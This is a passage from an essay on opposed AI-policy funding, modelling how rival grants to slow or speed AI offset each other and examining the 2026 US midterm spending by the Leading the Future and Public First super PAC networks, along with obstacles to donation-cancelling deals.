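In the basic model, one kind of mistake can't be undone. A funder of Slow and a funder of Lead can each be wrong, but each can offset the other. Bostrom and colleagues mention that actors who disagree about a reversible action may end up in a "costly tug-o-war", but they don't model this.

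Suppose five foundations have $10 million each, and a slowdown is harmful, so that a grant to Slow is worth −1 point and a grant to Lead +1. Each foundation estimates the value of slowing down with the same random error as before and funds whichever grant looks good. There is a 57.8% chance that at least one foundation funds Slow, but the group does harm overall only if three or more do, which has a 3.1% chance. A single foundation with all $50 million would do harm 15.9% of the time.

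Several independent funders therefore protect against ending up on the wrong side, but they don't raise the average result, which is about 3.4 points out of a possible 5 for both the five foundations and the single one. If the five voted first and all followed the majority, they would average 4.7. The vote wouldn't help if they all made the same errors, as they might if they relied on the same few experts.

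These results hold only if the effects of grants add up, which isn't true of some interventions. One developer can start a race, and a halt may fail if one capable country stays out. Bostrom and colleagues treat the second case as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and cite the veto that each permanent member of the UN Security Council holds. Suppose that five governments must all join a halt and that each independently has a 15.9% chance of misjudging it. If the halt would be good, there is a 57.8% chance that at least one government wrongly refuses. If it would be bad, the chance that all five wrongly join is about 1 in 10,000.

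Under these assumptions, each government is equally likely to err in either direction, but almost all of the group's errors are towards carrying on. The principle of conformity then implies opposite advice for different actors. A developer considering speeding up alone should hesitate, and so should a government considering refusing a halt alone.

The principle doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two original foundations, since a vote would end in a tie. Deference works only if both sides practise it. If only the hopeful foundation moved its money to Common, the worried foundation would fund Slow unopposed, and the result would be the top right cell of their table.

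### Opposed money in the 2026 elections

The clearest recent case of organised groups spending against each other over AI is the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Most of the money came through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a rival network, Public First, followed some months later to counter it. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Its nonprofit, Public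 First Action, campaigns for AI safety, has ties to three super PACs and received $20 million from Anthropic, according to *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026).

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals from after the vote, when two of the races involving Leading the Future were still undecided. The Florida figures come from Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

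| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |
| Florida's 25th district | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, who won | About $857,000 for Scott Singer, who lost |

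The success rates don't show which side was more persuasive, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The totals also depend on what they include. A tracker run by the writer Molly White gives $79 million for all AI super PACs, but it covers only House and Senate seats.

The largest clash was the June primary in New York. Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Sledge found from election filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this one candidate, slightly less than the sums in the table imply. Other outside groups brought the total spent on Bores above $40 million, and he lost.

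If each dollar spent for him offset one spent against him, about $16 million of the networks' $23 million had no net effect, leaving $7 million in his favour. His defeat doesn't refute this, because nobody knows how he would have done without the spending. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result may have changed policy less than one would expect from the sums spent.

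The money also provoked reactions that a simple sum of dollars on each side misses. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future's part in the race mobilised supporters of AI safety. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving the group another $25 million. In Florida, the group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

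Wealthy people and companies paid for opposite results, but because both sides had commercial and political motives, their spending doesn't prove that they disagree about how hard alignment is. Leading the Future's main donors have money or careers in companies that new rules would affect. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might gain from rules it already follows. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the industry's aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

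The groups' public arguments also have little to do with alignment. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that donors on the industry's side speak of losing to China, while safety and transparency groups warn about jobs, children and the environment. Someone who expected alignment to be easy could support Public First because of job losses, and someone who expected it to be hard could support Leading the Future for fear of China. Both networks also promote AI, so they disagree about how closely to regulate it, a much narrower question than the choice between Slow and Lead.

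### What stands in the way of a deal

The two foundations would need to trust each other. Ord distinguishes between trusting that the other side will do what it promised and trusting that it would not have done the same thing anyway.

The first kind is easier to establish. Foundations can show each other their accounts every year and end the deal if one of them cheats, which turns the single game into a repeated one. The worried foundation would gain 1.4 points by cheating once but lose 2 points in every later round, so it should keep its word if it thinks each further round is at least 41% likely. For the hopeful foundation, 9% is enough. However, people who expect alignment to be hard often also think that little time remains, which gives them less reason to protect a long relationship.

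The foundations could also deposit money with a third party and lose it if they cheat. If the worried foundation's deposit went to Lead after a breach, about $2.9 million would be enough to deter the foundation from cheating, provided that the third party always caught the breach. If the third party had only a 50% chance of catching it, the deposit would have to be twice as large.

Political networks are harder to check than foundations. Citation Needed, which runs White's tracker, lists a nonprofit arm of Leading the Future that doesn't have to disclose its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's findings, reports that the network moved over $30 million through new Delaware corporations. If the two networks had agreed to stay out of New York, either could have paid for similar advertisements under another name. Anthropic barred Public First Action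 from using its gift on elections, but money for a group's other work can free its remaining funds for campaigning.

Knowing what the other side would have done without the deal is harder, and this uncertainty gives people a reason to make threats. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a blog post on Ord's idea, compares the problem to a neighbour who offers, for money, not to add a storey that would block a homeowner's sea view. The homeowner can't tell whether the neighbour ever wanted the storey. If vegetarians paid people to give up meat, some might eat it only to be paid for promising to stop.

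Suppose the hopeful foundation's *h* is really 0.25. It values Lead at 0.75 points and Common at 1, so it would fund Common anyway. The worried foundation would then fund Slow, and the result would be worth 3.4 points to the worried foundation and 0.25 to the hopeful one. But if the hopeful foundation threatens to fund Lead unless the other drops Slow, and the other believes it, both fund Common. The hopeful foundation gains 1.75 points from the bluff and the worried one loses 1.4. Ord doubts that such incentives would do harm overall, because people would stop offering trades that made things worse. That is only partly reassuring, since the bluffer gains and has no reason to stop. A foundation that had published its credences and grants for years would find it harder to bluff.

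A deal can also change where other donors give. As *Counterfactual Trust* points out, a gift to a charity that needs only a limited amount may free another donor to give elsewhere. Suppose a third foundation, also worried, had planned to give Common $10 million, and Common can use only $20 million. Without a deal, the gifts to Slow and Lead cancel out and Common gets the third foundation's $10 million, which the hopeful foundation values at 1 point. With the deal, the first two foundations fill Common's budget and the third gives its money to Slow. The hopeful foundation values this outcome at 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 points, which is less than if it had refused the deal.

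The law limits deals over elections. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge offered to match donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats, send the matched money to charity and pass the surplus to the party that had raised more. Its founder asked the Federal Election Commission for advice, the commissioners split 3–3, and the site closed before anyone could trade. A federal court has allowed voters in different states to swap votes when no money changes hands, and Ord knew of nothing to prevent an arrangement like Repledge's for donations outside elections. Two foundations that pay for research and advocacy would therefore probably have more freedom to make such a deal than the two AI networks had in New York.

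The funders would also have to agree on an exchange rate. Blocking a law in Congress is usually easier than passing one, so a dollar spent against regulation may do more than a dollar spent for it. Ord suggests letting donors name a rate, such as cancelling each of their dollars against 80 cents on the other side. That could work for foundations, but each would have a reason to exaggerate how effective its grantees are.

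### Whether opposed campaigns do some good

A deal also gives up any good the two campaigns do by opposing each other. The campaigns may leave the public better informed or the rules better written, though they may also make politics more partisan. Ord expects most donors to value these side effects at a small fraction of their donations, and to find a charity they value more. For the two foundations, the side effects of Slow and Lead would have to be worth more than 2 points in total to outweigh two grants to Common.

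The New York primary offers some support for the idea. Bot Mutiny quotes Bores as telling Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and two thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. But many things worried voters in 2026, including data centres and a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and Bores had lost, so he had reason to see some benefit in the spending.

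The two foundations may also disagree about whether more attention is good. If it made the public want AI to slow down, the worried foundation would welcome the change, and the hopeful one might count it as harm.

A better defence of opposed campaigns starts from Armstrong's remark that courts, markets, politics and universities get useful results out of biased people. A defence lawyer and a prosecutor each present one side, and the jury hears more than either would have told it alone. This only works if someone can judge the arguments. The voters of New York's 12th district could choose between Bores and Lasher, but their choice gave no evidence about whether today's alignment methods will still work on more capable systems.
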